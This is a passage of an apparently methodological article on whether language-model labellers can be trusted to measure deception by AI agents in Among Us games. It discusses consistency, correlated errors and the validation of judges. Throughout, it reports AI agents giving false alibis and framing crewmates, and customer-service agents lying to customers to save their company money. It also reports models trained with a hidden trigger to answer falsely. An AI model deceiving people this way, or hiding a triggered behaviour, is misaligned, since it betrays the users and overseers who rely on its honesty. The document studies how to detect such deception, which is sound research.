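Milkowski and Weninger also support Gemini's labels with comparisons that involve no people. They ran Gemini three times on all 34,882 utterances to check whether its labels stayed the same, and they compared its labels with ChatGPT's on the sample of 50. Some researchers go further and treat the label that several models agree on as the correct one. Labels can agree in all of these ways and still be wrong, but some kinds of agreement are much better evidence than others.

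### Running the same model again

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different label the next time. Milkowski and Weninger report how often the three runs matched, and the last row of this table follows from their figures.

| | Deception | Speech acts |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in all three runs | 87.2% | 40.9% |
| Same label in two of the three | 11.5% | 58.8% |
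| Three different labels | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Average agreement between two runs | 91.0% | 60.5% |

(Any two runs match on every utterance where all three do, and on average on a third of those where exactly two do.)

Agreement between pairs of the three deception runs averaged 91.0%. The closest pair agreed on 96.9% of utterances and the least similar pair on 87.8%, so the remaining pair agreed on about 88.4%. One run therefore differed from each of the other two on about 12% of utterances, or more than 4,000. At the published rates, Gemini labelled only about 1,000 utterances as falsification or concealment. The number of lies could therefore have changed a lot between runs, depending on which labels changed, but the paper doesn't report which ones did.

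The speech-act labels were much less stable. Two runs of Gemini agreed with each other on only 60.5% of utterances, about as often as Gemini agreed with ChatGPT in the sample (62%) and less often than it agreed with people (72%). Milkowski and Weninger describe the differences between runs as "minor stochastic variation" and point out that the three runs gave three different labels on only 0.3% of utterances. That is weak evidence of consistency, because if Gemini was mostly choosing between two labels, at least two of the three runs had to match.

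The study reports that 98% of utterances were labeled directives, but with labels this unstable, the runs can't all have reached that share. On average, they used the label for at most 80% of utterances. A majority vote over the runs could explain the difference. If all three runs chose "directive" for 40% of utterances and exactly two chose it for another 58%, the vote would give 98%, although the runs would average only about 79%. But if the 98% came from a single run, the other two averaged at most about 71%, and the result depended heavily on which run the researchers reported.

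If each utterance has one correct label, then disagreement between runs proves that some labels are wrong. On that assumption, an average run of Gemini can get at most 80% of the speech acts and 95% of the deception labels right. Agreement between runs proves much less, since a program that always answers "equivocation" would give the same labels on every run.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared scores from two small language models with those of nine people. Each model scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score. Qwen2.5-7B was slightly less consistent (92.3%), and its scores correlated slightly better with the human average (0.340). LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and its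 scores for mathematics answers were almost unrelated to the human ones.

This was a small study of weak models, and the answers came from an even weaker one, a version of GPT-2. The nine people's scores also correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of quality. Still, the study is a clear example of a judge that is very consistent but mostly disagrees with people.

A model that checks its own answer can also repeat its mistake. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. When the instructions called for a false answer, the models rated the chance that their deceptive answers were true at 5% to 12% on average. But two of the models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, rated that chance at 84% and 87%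 on average.

### Comparing Gemini with ChatGPT

Milkowski and Weninger don't report how often ChatGPT agreed with people, but their other figures limit what that rate could be. Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on 64% of the sample, so they differed on 36%. If Gemini's 86% agreement with people is an average over the two coders, it differed from each coder on an average of 14%.

Gemini differed from a human coder on 36% of utterances and from ChatGPT on 14%. ChatGPT therefore differed from the coder on at most 36% + 14% = 50% of utterances, which would happen if the two sets of disagreements didn't overlap. It differed on at least 36% − 14% = 22%, which would happen if it matched the coder every time it differed from Gemini. Its agreement with the coder was therefore between 50% and 78%.

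Gemini was closer to people in the sample even at the top of that range. But at 78%, ChatGPT would also have agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other (73%), even though the two models disagreed on more than a third of the labels.

The overlap rule also limits how often ChatGPT could have used each label. If Gemini labelled 91% of the sample as equivocation, as it did in the full set, then ChatGPT used that label for at most 100% + 64% − 91% = 73% of utterances. ChatGPT must also have used it for at least 55%, because other labels could account for at most 9 of the 64 percentage points of agreement.

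Equivocation would then have been the most common label under either model, but ChatGPT would have given 27% to 45% of utterances some other label, compared with Gemini's 9%. If a third of that 27% were falsification, the rate of outright lying would be about 9%, four times the published 2.2%. The rate could also have stayed very low if ChatGPT had labeled most of those utterances concealment or uninterpretable. The choice of Gemini therefore matters more for the claim that agents hardly ever lie than for the claim that they are often vague.

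This calculation assumes that Gemini's label shares were the same in the sample as in the full set. If Gemini used equivocation for only 80% of the sample, ChatGPT could have used it for up to 84%, more than Gemini did. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 64% agreement runs from about 50% to 76%. Agreement of 76% would raise the limit on ChatGPT's equivocation share from 73% to 85%.

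The choice of model can reverse a result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label answers from medical chatbots, including whether each answer told the patient to seek medical care. OLMo's labels showed one chatbot giving this advice more often when the patient's question lacked detail, while Qwen's labels of the same answers showed it giving the advice less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

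The three labellers had an average kappa of only 0.118 with each other. Llama and OLMo agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer recommended a test or a specialist, but their kappa was 0 because both almost always answered "no". Larger models would probably agree more, but the Among Us study would also have benefited from Liu and colleagues' advice to use several labellers and publish their agreement.

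What agreement shows also depends on what the models can see. Asad and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano to flag deceptive answers, and gave it the question, the answering model's written reasoning and the correct answer or expected behaviour. Its flags matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of its flags that people also made with the share of people's flags that it found.) Two judges with that information can agree because it is enough to decide whether an answer is deceptive, whereas two judges that read only an utterance can agree because it sounds evasive to both.

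### Models make many of the same mistakes

The two model judges' scores in Tiwari's study correlated at 0.531 with each other, but only at 0.275 and 0.340 with human scores. If the judges had shared only what each had in common with the human scores, their expected correlation would have been about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). Most of their agreement therefore came from something that affected both models' scores but not the human scores.

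Larger studies find the same tendency in more capable models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

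Models from the same company were more alike in their mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

Agreement between models can easily exceed what random guessing would produce, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes this partly to options that look right. A person who didn't know the law might choose them too. In deception labelling, equivocation could be the tempting wrong answer whenever an honest speaker is vague.

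Researchers can also measure whether models fail on the same items. This matters most when there are only two labels, because two models that are both wrong must give the same label. The usual measure, error correlation, is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always fail on the same items.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors were when they picked the better of two chatbot answers. Five small models had an average error correlation of 0.20 on the RewardBench benchmark. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three much stronger models from different companies. These three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

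Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their agreement can still be better evidence. The last three rows of this table are calculated for two judges with each group's average accuracy and error correlation.

| | Small models, RewardBench | Strong models, RewardBench | Strong models, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 66% | 92% | 71% |
| Error correlation | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
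| How often two judges agree | 64% | 94% | 84% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| The same, if their mistakes were independent | 79% | 99% | 86% |

On RewardBench, when two strong models agreed, they were wrong about 5% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that rate would have been less than 1%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of paired answers, the strong models still agreed on most items, but about a quarter of their shared answers were wrong. Labelling deception without a game log is probably closer to this harder case, although none of these studies tested deception labels.

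The cause of the correlated errors is still unclear. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the items were for small models, the correlation among strong models hardly changed on RewardBench. When they trained small models on preferences, a common step in building chatbots, the error correlation fell slightly. Using models from different companies doesn't seem to reduce the correlation much. The six strong models they tested had an average error correlation of 0.42 across companies, and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini.

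### How much a panel of models adds

If models share mistakes, a vote among them is worth less than the number of voters suggests. Researchers express this as a number of effective votes, borrowing a formula from survey sampling. For k judges with an average error correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6.

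All nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If their mistakes had been independent, almost none of the unanimous labels would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them more alike, and the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.9.

Kohli repeated the test on other tasks, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar comparison for a panel of 15.

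| Task | Models | Effective votes | Majority vote was right | Best single model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 9 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | Not reported | 84.3% | 90.5% |

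The majority vote was never clearly better than the best model. Panels can still be useful, because nobody can tell which model is best without correct labels to test them on, and a vote avoids the risk of picking the worst one. But for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so the vote often overruled a correct answer.

Kohli's "correct" label for the first three tasks was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' mistakes may be defensible minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only about 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide four to six on the same three tasks. For this estimate, Kohli drew labels at random from the pool of 100. This method assumes that people are interchangeable and may make them look more independent than a coding team trained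 together.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench test, adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes, and its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

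Researchers can also overstate their results if they count every model's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 items, each with votes from ten models. On one type of task, treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations produced a statistically significant result in 28% of samples where a test that counted only the 100 items did not.

### Using unanimous models as the standard

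In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) uses a panel of models to set the correct labels. The benchmark, ContentBench, contains 1,000 invented social media posts about research, each labelled as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a description of procedure. A post entered the benchmark only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then tested 59 models against these labels, and the best matched 99.8% of them.

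The unanimity rule removes borderline posts, so the score describes performance on clear cases. There were few to remove, since the three models agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the main half of the benchmark. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the posts, with instructions to keep them easy for a person to interpret. A post in the main half also had to receive the label its writer intended, which can't be required of real posts or real utterances in a game because they don't come with an intended category.

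The top five models all came from Google or OpenAI, whose larger models wrote the posts and helped set the labels. These five models may have been the best of those tested. They may also have classified the posts the same way the larger models did, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

Haman checked all 1,000 labels for obvious errors, which gives some protection against mistakes all three models shared. But one person was reviewing labels the models had already assigned, so anchoring is possible, as it was when Liang and colleagues showed people a model's verdicts. Haman calls the labels a "high-consensus reference" rather than objective truth, and cautions that the scores don't show that models match trained human coders.

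Grading classifiers against models' answers can also rank them wrongly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this method tended to overrate models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because they lost points where they were right and the key was wrong. A classifier better than the panel at spotting lies could lose points in the same way.

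If Milkowski and Weninger had applied a unanimity rule in their Among Us study, keeping only the utterances on which Gemini and ChatGPT agreed, they would have dropped 18 of the 50. Gemini would then have scored 100% on the other 32, because its own labels would have been part of the standard. The dropped utterances would probably have included many like the line about being near Storage, where it is hardest to tell vagueness from concealment or a lie.

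## Does agreement with people show that a label is true?

Agreement with people is good evidence that a label is true only if the people are usually right. Psychologists measure how often people are right about deception by having some people lie or tell the truth and asking others to judge their statements. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, half of them lies and all less than a minute long.

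The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Bond and DePaulo point out that this small ability is larger than many well-known effects in social psychology, but it is still far too weak for one person's judgment to be treated as the truth.

A detector that was always right would agree with an average judge on only 54% of statements. The other figures in this table follow from the same averages.

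| | Right | Agrees with an average judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 54% |
| Another average judge, with independent mistakes | 54% | 51% |
| Program that always answers "true" | 50% | 57% |

The program that labels every statement "true" agrees with people more than the perfect detector does, because people answer "true" 57% of the time. A researcher who chose between the two by their agreement with people would pick the one that never detects a lie.

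Better judges are hard to find. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that accuracy varies little between settings and that people barely differ in their ability to detect deception. They differ more in how suspicious they are. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Two teams of coders could therefore report quite different amounts of deception even if they were equally good at recognizing it.

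Real judges may also agree with each other more than the 51% in the table, since that figure assumes independent mistakes. Bond and DePaulo argue that people share a picture of the liar as someone who fidgets, avoids eye contact and looks tormented. Several judges will probably mistake an honest but nervous speaker who fits this picture for a liar, which raises their agreement and lowers their accuracy.

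Coders who label transcripts have some advantages over these judges. They can reread a statement, and they usually have written definitions, whereas Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that trained judges or gave them systematic aids. But having a text to read doesn't seem to be enough, since *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports that people also perform at chance level when asked directly how deceptive a written statement is.

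### Programs that do better than people

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) studied fake hotel reviews that people had written to sound authentic. Its best classifier distinguished these from real reviews with nearly 90% accuracy. Readers find it hard to tell the two apart, and *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) notes that most people's tendency to trust too much makes it harder.

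Suppose that two readers each label 60% of the reviews correctly and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The readers would agree with each other on 52% of reviews, and a classifier with 90% accuracy would agree with each of them on 58%. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, which would agree with each reader on 50%, so agreement with people would greatly understate the classifier's accuracy.

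Models trained on known lies and truths often outperform people at telling the two apart. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 such models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy.

In *RogueAI*, a simple regression identified which of two AI agents was deceptive more often than players did (75.6% against 56.6%, across 415 games). Players could ask each agent up to four questions about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Those who asked about specific facts did no better than those who didn't, and those who accused an agent directly were right only about half the time. The regression used the agents' style instead. The deceptive agent answered with questions of its own three times as often as the truthful one, and it hedged in 29.8%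 of its turns, compared with 16.6%. Even a rule that picked the agent with fewer words was right in 60.8% of games.

The regression's task was easier than classifying single utterances, because it could compare two agents, exactly one of which was deceptive. Labelling every hedged turn as deceptive would work much less well, because about 36% of hedged turns came from the truthful agent and the rule would miss 70% of the deceptive agent's turns. The game also records only which agent had permission to lie. That agent could also tell the truth, so its role alone isn't enough to identify which of its answers were lies.

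*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* casts doubt on whether such cues work in general. Its dataset, DeFaBel, consists of German and English texts by people who were asked to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. A text counts as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement is true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth would be writing deceptively if they argued that the Earth goes around the Sun.

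The researchers tested cues that earlier work had linked to lying, such as hedging, shorter texts and fewer concrete details. None had more than a negligible correlation with deception in DeFaBel. Classifiers also performed close to chance, including some that had done well on other deception datasets. The researchers suspect those earlier successes came largely from how the datasets were built. For example, if genuine reviews come from a website and fake ones from paid writers, a classifier can learn to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about lying.

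Together, the results from *RogueAI* and DeFaBel show that vagueness can be a useful sign of deception in one setting but not in another. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent under questioning has a reason to dodge, while everyone who wrote for DeFaBel was trying to argue a case, whether or not they believed it. Researchers who want to use vagueness as a sign of deception in Among Us need to test it there.

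### How agreement can select the worse classifier

Suppose researchers have 200 statements, each either deceptive or honest, and coders whose consensus labels are right on 140 of them (70%). Classifier A is right on 85% of the statements, and its mistakes are independent of the coders'. Classifier B is right on 65%, because it makes all 60 of the coders' mistakes and ten more.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
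|---|---|---|
| Right where the coders are right (140 statements) | 119 | 130 |
| Right where the coders are wrong (60 statements) | 51 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 65% |
| Agreement with the coders | 64% | 95% |

Classifier A agrees with the coders on 128 of the 200 statements (119 where both are right and nine where both are wrong). Classifier B agrees with them on 190 (130 where both are right and 60 where both are wrong). Researchers who chose by agreement would pick B and would probably conclude that A wasn't good enough to use.

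A classifier that agrees with coders more often than the coders are right must share some of their errors. If the coders are right on 70% of statements and the classifier agrees with them on 95%, both can be right on at most 70%. They must therefore both be wrong on at least 25%, so the classifier can be at most 75% accurate.

The same limit applies to the Among Us study. If its two coders were right on 70% of utterances on average, and Gemini's 86% is its average agreement with them, then Gemini was wrong on at least 16% of utterances. Nobody knows how accurate the coders were, but if they were often wrong, a higher agreement score would have meant a higher minimum error rate for Gemini.

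A small number of true labels would solve the problem. If A's mistakes are also independent of B's, A would score higher than B about 99% of the time on a random sample of 50 statements with known true labels. Milkowski and Weninger had people label the same number of utterances for their check.

### Labelling wording is different from detecting lies

The people in the experiments behind the 54% figure had to decide whether a stranger was lying, whereas the Among Us coders had to say which kind of deceptive language an utterance contained. Someone can be bad at spotting lies and still recognize a vague sentence, so the figure does not show that the coders were nearly guessing.

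Some evidence suggests that people are better at judging wording than honesty. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a study by Verschuere and colleagues (2023) in which people who judged directly whether statements were deceptive were right 50% to 52% of the time. When people rated only how detailed a statement was, their ratings separated lies from truths with 65% to 70% accuracy. The ratings therefore contained information that people didn't use when they judged honesty directly.

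Whether agreement can show that a label is correct depends on what makes the label correct. Resnick and colleagues distinguish between objective and subjective labels. An objective label, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, is right or wrong regardless of what people think. A subjective label, such as whether a joke is funny, is correct if it matches people's judgments.

Disagreement among raters means different things depending on whether a label is subjective or objective. Suppose 90% of raters say that one post breaks a community's rules and 60% say that another does. If the label is subjective, the first post is a worse violation. If it is objective and both posts break the rules, the first is just easier to recognize as a violation.

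Falsification is objective in the sense that a false alibi is still false even if nine out of ten readers believe it. Their agreement shows how convincing the alibi is.

A concealment label depends on what the speaker saw and said, which are matters of fact, and on whether an honest player would have said more. The second question is partly a judgment about relevance, and experienced players can reasonably disagree on it.

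Readers' judgments are stronger evidence when the label is equivocation. If nearly all informed readers find "I was near Storage earlier" evasive as an answer to a particular question, that is close to what it means for the answer to be evasive. A classifier that predicts their reaction well is measuring something real, so agreement with people is a sensible way to test it.

Resnick and colleagues stress that raters should represent the people whose judgment matters. They cite Sen and colleagues (2015), who found that algorithms could do well against labels from crowd workers and worse against labels from other groups. For Among Us, suitable raters would know the game and be able to see what the speaker had seen. Someone who reads only the utterance might call it evasive when it was the most precise answer the speaker could give.

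Even then, the readers' agreement would show only that the agents' language is vague. To show that the vagueness is deceptive, as Milkowski and Weninger conclude, researchers also need to know what the speaker knew and what the vague wording was for.

Labels on dialogue also leave out deception that involves no words. Ahn and colleagues point out that agents also deceive through their actions and positions, which in their version of the game happens while players move around doing tasks. Before the meeting starts, an impostor that pretends to do a task has already deceived anyone watching. A study of transcripts can therefore report the proportions of different kinds of verbal deception, but not of deception as a whole.

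### Checking alibis against the game log

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built a version of Among Us called AmongUs-X that measures deception without anyone reading the transcripts. It covers 21 language models and more than 8,700 games. The simulator records which room each agent was in at every step, so a program can compare what agents say about their movements with where they went.

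One of its measures, alibi grounding, compares the rooms that an agent claims to have visited with the rooms it did visit:

alibi grounding = rooms both claimed and visited / rooms claimed or visited

Suppose an impostor visited Admin and Electrical but claims to have visited Admin, Medbay and Storage. One room is on both lists and four rooms appear in total, so the score is 0.25. An honest crewmate who visited four rooms and mentions only one also scores 0.25. The measure penalizes leaving out a room as much as inventing one.

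So a low score isn't evidence of lying. When models played against copies of themselves, even crewmates averaged only 0.48 to 0.65, depending on the model. The measure also ignores when the agent was in each room. An impostor that visited Medbay before or after the kill can claim to have been there during it without lowering its score.

AmongUs-X also checks individual claims. When an agent says that it was in Admin at a certain time, the simulator shows the listeners whether the log confirms or contradicts the claim. This is much closer to what a researcher needs for labelling falsification, because the check includes the time and doesn't penalize the agent for leaving out other rooms. But it can only check statements that the log covers, and the log records movements, so it can't be used to check claims about motives or suspicions.

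A statement that contradicts the game log can also be a mistake rather than a lie, and language models make many such mistakes. Mirakhor found that agents often referred to rooms they had never visited, and added a filter that rejected impossible statements before other players could read them.

| Share of utterances in meetings | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmates' utterances with a hallucination | 26.3% | 7.8% |
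| Impostors' utterances with a deceptive alibi | 17.8% | 54.6% |

In the first column, without the filter, crewmates made things up by mistake more often than impostors offered false alibis, although the two rows don't count exactly the same thing. A program that labeled every false statement as falsification would have mislabeled many statements by agents that had no reason to lie. If the Llama 3.2 agents in Milkowski and Weninger's games made similar mistakes, checking their statements only against the log would overstate how often they lied.

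The same records could help identify concealment. For each agent, the simulator lists the rooms it occupied, the players it met there and any kills it witnessed. A researcher could look for impostors or crewmates that witnessed a kill and didn't mention it in the meeting. None of the eight measures in AmongUs-X does this. Such a check would show that the agent had received the information, but someone would still have to decide whether the information was relevant and whether the agent had lost track of it.

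### Asking agents what they believe

A lie or an evasive answer is meant to change what listeners believe, and AmongUs-X measures that change directly. Each agent privately gives the probability that each other player is an impostor, once just before the discussion and again just before the vote. An impostor's "deceptive efficacy" is how much the crewmates' suspicion of it falls, on average, between those two points.

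For example, suppose three crewmates suspect an impostor with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 before the discussion, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 afterward. Their average suspicion rises by 0.1, so the impostor's score is −0.1.

When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005. Crewmates usually left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than they had been at the start. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving until time runs out, without ever deceiving anyone in this sense. In games between different models, an impostor's rating, based on how often it won, had a correlation of only 0.22 with its deceptive efficacy, so win rates are a poor measure of deception.

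The averages don't support "without ever", because a model with a negative average can still have deceived crewmates in many meetings. The score also reflects everything that happens in the discussion, including accurate accusations by other players. If suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.4 to 0.6 but would have reached 0.9 without the impostor's lie, the lie has worked, but the impostor still gets a negative score.

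Belief scores measure how an utterance affects listeners, so researchers can't use them to decide which label it should have. A speaker can tell a lie that nobody believes, or mislead people by accident with an honest remark. The scores could help test whether vague answers mislead anyone, if researchers compared how beliefs changed after vague and specific answers to similar questions.

Knowing what the speaker believed would help more in separating lies from mistakes. AmongUs-X estimates agents' beliefs in two ways. Agents state their probabilities in words, and they also answer "Is this player the impostor?" with a forced yes or no, while the researchers record the probability the model gives each answer. Mirakhor considers the second method closer to what the model infers, because an impostor's stated beliefs may be part of its cover story. But this method was available for only 11 of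 the 21 models, because the companies behind the others don't provide those probabilities.

Crewmates' stated suspicions were quite trustworthy. In games between different models, when crewmates gave a player a 70% chance of being an impostor, that player was an impostor about 70% of the time, and the match was similarly close at other levels. But this doesn't show that impostors, which have something to hide, also answer honestly in private.

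The questions are also about who the impostors are, so they don't show whether an agent knows that its alibi is false. Just before each agent speaks, researchers could ask it privately where it had been. An agent that gives the right room in private and a different one in the meeting is probably lying, while one that gives the same wrong room both times is probably mistaken. This check would miss a liar careful enough to give the same false answer both times.

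### What is still missing is intent

Datasets with known lies get around the problem of intent by creating the lies themselves, and each does so in a slightly different way.

| | What the researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews | Which reviews people wrote as fakes | Whether the classifier learned signs of lying or of where the text came from |
| *RogueAI* | Which agent had permission to deceive | Which of its answers were deceptive |
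| DeFaBel | Whether the writer reported believing the argument | Whether the report was honest, and whether people would write the same way when lying by choice |

In later versions of DeFaBel, the researchers also asked writers about their beliefs both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can persuade the person making the argument. This helps avoid labeling a text deceptive when the writer changed their mind while writing it.

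AmongUs-X comes closest to recording intent in a game. After an impostor kills someone, the simulator picks a room that the impostor should claim to have been in, and the impostor's instructions include both this alibi and what really happened. The instructions also offer the options of framing a crewmate or claiming that the victim was alive somewhere else. If the impostor claims to have been in the suggested room, researchers know that the statement is false and that the impostor had been given the correct information.

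Utterances like these would make a good test for a classifier such as Gemini. Researchers could measure how many of the known false alibis it labels as falsification and how many as equivocation, without relying on anyone's impression of the wording. They couldn't use them to estimate how often agents lie without prompting, because the simulator suggested the lies and the filter made false alibis about three times as common.

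Comparing crewmates with impostors is another way to learn about intent without inferring it for each utterance. Both can run on the same model and have similar problems with memory, but only impostors have a killing to cover up. If impostors make false or vague statements about their movements much more often than crewmates do, the difference is probably due to their role. The comparison can show that a role makes agents more deceptive on average, but not whether a particular impostor that says it was "near Storage" is hiding something or doesn't remember.

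## Can a classifier chosen for human agreement be used to count deception?

A classifier that agrees well with people can still give a badly wrong count of lies. It may have been chosen partly because of a lucky score, and a good overall score is a poor guide to how often it misses a rare category. Researchers can measure both problems and correct for much of the second, but they need more than 50 human labels and must choose carefully which statements people label.

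### Picking a winner inflates its score

Milkowski and Weninger tried two models on 50 utterances and kept the one that agreed more with people. The higher score in such a comparison is often partly due to chance. Suppose that several classifiers would each agree with people on 80% of utterances in the long run, and that their errors are independent. In a sample of 50, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points. On average, the higher of two scores is 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the highest of five is 1.16 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above.

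| Classifiers compared | True agreement of each | Winner's average score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 3 points |
| 5 | 80% | 87% | 7 points |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

Real models tend to fail on the same items, so their scores rise and fall together and selection inflates the winner's score less. The inflation is also smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest, because it would have won anyway. With two candidates, selection probably added no more than about three points to Gemini's 86%. But every version of a prompt counts as another candidate, so a team that tries five prompts on each of two models is choosing among ten.

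Ordinary sampling error is a bigger problem with 50 utterances. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 93% for a score of 43 out of 50 (86%), and about 58% to 83% for a score of 36 out of 50 (72%). We can't tell from this overlap whether the first score is really higher, because both scores come from the same utterances. A sample with many easy utterances raises both, so the difference between them can vary less than either score does.

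A paired test takes this into account. Suppose a classifier matches coder A on 43 utterances and coder B matches coder A on 36. The test uses only the utterances on which exactly one of the two matches coder A, and calculates how often coin tosses would divide them at least as unevenly. If the classifier matched coder A on all 36 of coder B's matches plus seven more, the split is seven to zero, and coin tosses would produce a split that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If the classifier alone matched coder A on 14 utterances and coder B alone did on seven, the totals are the same, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 19% of the time. The published percentages for Among Us fit either case, so readers need the labels for each utterance to run the test.

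### Checking the choice on new items

Researchers can check whether a classifier scored best by chance by testing it again on items not used to choose it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this for KnownLieBench, a test of whether customer-service agents lie to save their company money. In one scenario, a customer is owed a refund to a credit card, but the company would rather give store credit. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, so that ignorance can't explain a later denial. Afterward, a language model acting as judge decides whether the agent made a false claim, and the claim counts only if the judge can quote it.

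To pick the judge, two people labelled 60 conversations, with the relevant policy facts in front of them, and settled their disagreements. The researchers developed the grading instructions on 30 of the conversations, and people labelled the other 30 only after those instructions were final. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on each set, and people could reject no more than 15% of its "lie" labels on either.

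| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | "Lie" labels people rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

All five judges did better on the held-out set, so there is no sign of inflated scores. The second set was probably easier. A jump from 0.60 to 0.97 also shows that 30 items give only a rough estimate of kappa. If half of the items are lies, a judge with a true kappa of 0.80 will fall below 0.70 on at least one of two such sets about a third of the time. A judge with a true kappa of 0.60 will reach 0.70 on a single set about one time in four, but on both only about one time in 15. Requiring judges to pass on both sets therefore rejects most weak judges, but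 also some good ones.

The researchers used GPT-5.1 as the judge, although Haiku had the higher kappa on both sets. They note that GPT-5.1 always produced output their program could read. They dropped a label for pressure and urgency from their results because the judge and the people disagreed about it in about a third of cases. They don't report how often the two people agreed with each other in their account of the validation, so readers can't tell whether either judge agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other.

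### Tests of whether a model may replace a coder

A fixed threshold such as 0.70 ignores how hard the task is for people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the classifier with each coder instead. Their test needs at least three coders and about 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one coder aside.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining coders the classifier matches and how many the set-aside coder matches. Whichever matches more of them wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
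3. Test whether the classifier's share of wins is significantly higher than the coder's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The classifier passes if it beats at least half of them.

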